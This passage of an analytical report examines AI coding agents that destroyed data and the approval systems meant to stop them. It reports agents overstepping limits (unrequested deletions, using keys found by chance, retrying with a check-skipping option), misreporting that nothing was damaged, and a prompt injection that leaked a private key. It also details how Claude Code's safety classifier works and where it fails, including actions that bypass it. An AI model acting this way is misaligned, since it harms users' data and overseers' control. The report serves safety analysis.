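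The old test copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location on the computer, in this case the developer's live files. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent's Python clean-up script was meant to avoid symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but did not recognise junctions. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live and the rest from the test copy. The script also destroyed most of the local version history, leaving a list of 7,221 file paths without the contents needed to restore the files.

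The numbers and supporting logs come from one Reddit post, which is no longer online. If they are accurate, the script was authorised at first, because clearing out the test copy was part of the job. But it was not suited to a folder full of junctions, and it followed them and deleted files that the developer had expressly protected.

A rule that allowed deletions only in the test folder would have approved these deletions unless it first looked up each file's real location, because the path of a file reached through a junction still begins with the test folder's name. Removing the agent's permission to delete anything in the live folder would have prevented the deletions without such a rule, since Windows applies the permissions of the location where a file is actually stored. A copy of the project on another machine would have made the loss recoverable.

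### Commands that delete the wrong thing

In all four cases, the commands parsed and named things that existed, but they were inapplicable or unauthorised. Reports of lost data would almost always show this pattern, which is also what one would expect from direct execution, because a command that fails to parse deletes nothing and is unlikely to be reported. The cases therefore don't indicate how often agents write malformed calls, but they do show that a check on grammar and names alone would have let these commands through.

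A fifth case fits the pattern less well. CNews's *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) describes a report that a Windows user posted on GitHub in October 2026. The user had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. One of its helper agents tried to remove temporary files left over from the analysis, but an error in the command deleted 116 gigabytes of personal files and projects instead. According to the headline, the user asked for the clean-up, but the article attributes the idea to the helper agent.

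CNews does not report the command or what was wrong with it. A faulty command can still be well-formed and resolvable, for example if a path containing a space loses its quotation marks and becomes two other paths that both exist. The fault then lies in how the model wrote the command or how the software delivered it, rather than in a misjudgement about the server or the user's wishes. Boyang Yang and colleagues measured such alterations on Windows, so the helper agent may have written a correct command that the software then changed. In either case, limiting the folders the agent could delete from would have prevented the loss.

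The deletion lasted about 50 minutes. The user tried to stop it and got a message that the task had stopped, but files kept disappearing. Once a process is running by itself, the harness or the operating system has to end it, because rejecting the agent's next call doesn't affect it.

### Anthropic's incident log and four causes

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. It includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database, as in the July case, and the upload of an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

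- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a key it happened to find.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test one.
- Prompt injection: planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's goal.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

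Anthropic has also published five examples adapted from the log. In one, an agent searches for other keys after an authentication error, which closely resembles the first half of the PocketOS incident. The table shows the other four.

| Situation | What the agent did | What the action lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) | Deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern | Authorisation, since the user may have meant only local branches |
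| A user said "cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Authorisation, since the job may have belonged to someone else |
| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Wrote a command to post the script on an outside website | Authorisation, since the script may have been confidential |
| A check failed before the release of new software | Tried again with an option that skips the check | Authorisation, and probably applicability |

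Anthropic chose these examples to show what its automated check is designed to block, so they are not a representative sample of the log. The cancelled job is the most relevant to grounding layers. The agent chose that job by name similarity, so Huang and colleagues' matching step could easily have selected the same one.

The public cases mostly fall under the first two causes. The Replit case looks like overeager behaviour, and the July and September deletions look like honest mistakes. The PocketOS case seems to involve both, since the agent used a key that wasn't meant for the task and apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one. In the October case, the clean-up may have been overeager, but a badly written or altered command doesn't fit neatly under any of the four causes.

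Sorting incidents by cause depends on what the agent had inferred about its situation, which outsiders can only guess. The missing property is usually easier to establish, because that requires only the command, the state of the system and the user's instructions. It is also more useful for choosing a safeguard. A clear label on a production volume might prevent an honest mistake but not an overeager deletion, while a key without deletion rights stops both. Anthropic likewise concludes that blocking the action is the defence for all four causes.

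None of the five public accounts mentions prompt injection, though a user who didn't look for planted text would not have found any. The injection cases that @IT lists involve theft rather than destruction. In one, which it attributes to the security company Kaspersky, an agent read an email with hidden instructions and sent out a private key. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see misalignment in practice. A report of deleted files could not show whether misalignment was the cause, because the command would look the same whatever the agent's goal.

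### Confessions, interested witnesses and missing rates

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record", and many news reports repeated it. But the model generated the reply in answer to an accusing question, with the transcript of the deletion in its context, and would probably have written much the same whatever had produced the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

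Parts of such a reply can be compared with other evidence. The agent quoted a rule against destructive Git (version-control) commands unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so a check that enforced this rule literally would have allowed the deletion. Checking the transcript can also establish whether the agent opened Railway's documentation beforehand, but no record can confirm that it "guessed". In another case, described in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude blamed the loss of lecture notes on its own "carelessness", which is a fitting apology but doesn't identify the faulty step. The professor later recovered the notes from Dropbox.

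Agents also misreport simple facts. In the October case, Claude Code checked that folders such as Documents still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders were already empty. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automated check, because an agent could justify a dangerous action with a persuasive but false explanation.

The people reporting these incidents also have interests. Crane had lost data, had contacted lawyers and blamed both Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab was defending Railway's product and promoting its other tools. Their agreement on the command is stronger evidence than either one's view of who was at fault. Most of the articles on PocketOS trace back to Crane's post, so more coverage doesn't necessarily mean more evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the case as incident 1469, based on three reports,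 and still uses the word "reportedly".

Sometimes the agent's involvement is in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television show. Sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be true if a person had given the agent too much access.

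Such reports also can't show how often agents destroy data, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, deletions that nobody noticed, and deletions that a user reversed without reporting them. Three of the five accounts here involve Claude Code and a fourth involves a Claude model in Cursor. This doesn't show that Claude deletes data more often than other models, because the number of people using each product for similar work is unknown.

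## Data on human approval and automated approval

A permission prompt can stop a valid command that nobody asked for if the prompt appears and the user reads it. Incident reports can't show how often that happens, but usage data give some idea. Nearly all the published figures concern Claude Code and come from its maker, Anthropic. Anthropic released most of them in August 2026 to explain why an automated check would replace permission prompts by default.

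### How often users turn prompts off

According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission prompts. Users can also write allow rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

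Allow rules range from permitting one harmless command to permitting almost any command. Anthropic writes that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which has much the same effect because a Python program can start any other program. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written a rule. The share of all users who have given the agent a nearly unrestricted shell is about half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

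None of these figures measures the share of actions that run without review, because Anthropic counts sessions and users. A session in bypass mode may contain many more actions than one with approval prompts. Some of these sessions presumably run in containers, as Anthropic recommends, where a wrong command does less harm.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not make the command's effect clear (some cases fall into both groups). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

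### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them without reading.

But most commands are safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command. A perfect reviewer then approves 99.9% of the prompts and someone who never reads them approves 100%, so the approval rate barely distinguishes the two. Real users rejected 3%, more than the perfect reviewer in this example, presumably because they also turn down commands that are harmless but unhelpful.

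Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests with care. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because it solves the wrong problem.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work. It warns agent developers against treating these approvals as evidence that a user wants the action approved automatically. To test whether people read approval prompts, researchers need to include one that a careful reader would reject.

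### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether people approve dangerous commands in a trial with 1,053 paid testers recruited by an outside research company. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

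Anthropic compared the testers with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier judged the same commands as the testers. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where tester and classifier disagreed, and the two cells where they agreed can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
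|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. Together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so the testers' review would have added very little to the classifier. The testers were also less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed (5%) than those it caught (15%).

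The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least from the start. Fatigue can also explain only a small part of the low overall rate, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

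If reviewers do tire, asking them about more actions can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request, and finds that the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. This result comes from the model alone, without data from human reviewers.

The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful. They were not working on their own projects, so a deletion would not have affected them, and they may have assumed that a study would not let them do any real damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) calls them developers. The difference matters because people who rarely use a shell would have had more trouble recognising a dangerous command.

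Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands from these sessions the classifier would have blocked. If it would have blocked many, its 89% would mean little. Anthropic also does not state how many different dangerous commands the trial used. If there were only a few, the result depends heavily on which ones Anthropic chose.

### Reviewers who blocked more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

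The difference from 13.6% has several plausible causes, and neither figure is a general rate of human attention. Yan described each action in plain language, including the data or money involved, and the session had only 18 prompts. More than a third of those actions were unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one unwanted action among dozens of routine requests.

In a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred ten, including all seven that went beyond what was requested. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven, so this group blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that reviewed everything. The difference is small enough to be chance.

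Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Even so, over a third of participants in both groups approved the permanent deletion.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Most chose "ask" over "allow" or "never", so they still had to decide when prompted. When a prompt about one of the seven actions appeared, this group approved it 66.8% of the time, more often than either of the other groups. Of the 148 unrequested actions that took effect in this group, participants had approved 133. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

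### How the automated check works

Claude Code's classifier blocks an action instead of asking the user about it. Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Before the classifier runs, the harness applies its rules, and many actions never get any further:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do actions that match one of the user's allow rules, except that auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any code, such as those for all Python commands.
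2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the same model processes the same input again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little overhead overall.

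In both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's text, which could be persuasive but false, and tool results, where injected instructions usually enter. A separate program scans tool results for injections and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

Anthropic tried two other inputs to the classifier. The classifier did worse on real examples of dangerous actions when the input included the agent's text and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it had no record of their requests.

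Suppose a user writes "remove the old test database" and the agent calls `delete_database(name="test_2026")`. The classifier receives the request and the call, but not the server's list of databases, so it can only judge which one is old by name. It is instructed to treat everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. It should therefore block this call, and also the correct call, which would delete `test_2024`. The agent would then have to ask which database the user means.

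When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The classifier also handles some code actions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does from its text, which is among the earlier tool calls. Code from elsewhere is harder to judge. Willison imagines a package with instructions to run a second program, `fetch-model-files`, before the tests. If that program steals data, the command doesn't show it, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the theft.

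By August, Anthropic had given the classifier some information about the state of the environment. For instance, the classifier receives a list of files with uncommitted changes before a Git command that could discard unsaved work. This list helps it judge whether the command is applicable as well as authorised.

### Error rates on real actions

In March, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked ordinary actions and how often it allowed dangerous ones. The ordinary actions were 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The dangerous ones included 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond its task. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outsiders.

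| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. A rate of 17% is only 9 of the 52 overeager actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, which excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

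In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

The company considers the classifier a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise turn off all prompts, but calls switching to it "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The August trial doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with typical testers rather than careful ones.

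Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo withheld others for a second test. Over both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

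In the August announcement, Anthropic also presents data from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, as evidence that auto mode is useful. False blocks alone could produce that figure, depending on how long Gusto's sessions are. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions and a session contains 26 such actions, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁶, or about 10%.

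### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The classifier did far worse in a test by researchers outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 system administration requests that had a clear goal but left open exactly what the agent could change or how much risk it could take. "Remove the old test database" would be one such request. The researchers then judged 253 actions that changed something.

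Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

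Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made nearly every request ambiguous. The 81.0% therefore doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday use. It does suggest that the classifier is weakest when the user's request leaves unclear what is allowed, which is also where Anthropic found most of the misses. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

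### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared the two forms of approval in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, limited to accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database counted as severity 7. The agent did unrequested harm of severity 7 or more in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

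Auto mode was optional at the time, so these users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random. Those who chose auto mode may have worked on different projects or had more experience with agents. Developers with access to a production database may well have kept manual approval because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions. Suppose that, out of 10,000 sessions in each mode, the safety systems flag 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto sessions, so auto mode would no longer have an advantage. Anthropic does not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't tell from the comparison which mode causes less harm per session.

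No approval or bypass rates for Codex or Gemini CLI appear to be public, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports how often coding agents act outside a task's scope. It covers about 7,500 runs on ordinary tasks without an attacker. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%.

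Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. On one set of tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user consented to, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that statement.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default within five months of its release. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview that users had to switch on, and advised them to keep using isolated environments. At first it was available only on the Team plan, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* noted on 25 March 2026.

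On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, and stopped charging these subscribers for the tokens the classifier used. The change took effect on 14 August, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. Users who had chosen another default might get a prompt asking whether to switch, and customers on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in.

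That exception has since ended. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose latest edition was checked against version 2.1.322 on 12 November, lists three cases that still start with manual approval: sessions that run without a user present, agents that developers build with Anthropic's software kit, and a configuration for American health data. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

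For users who had never changed their settings, the new default has a model review most shell commands that a person used to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They can review these changes without leaving auto mode, because the harness applies explicit "ask" and "deny" rules before the classifier. An "ask" rule for `delete_database` makes Claude Code prompt the user each time the agent calls that function, and a "deny" rule blocks the call in every mode.
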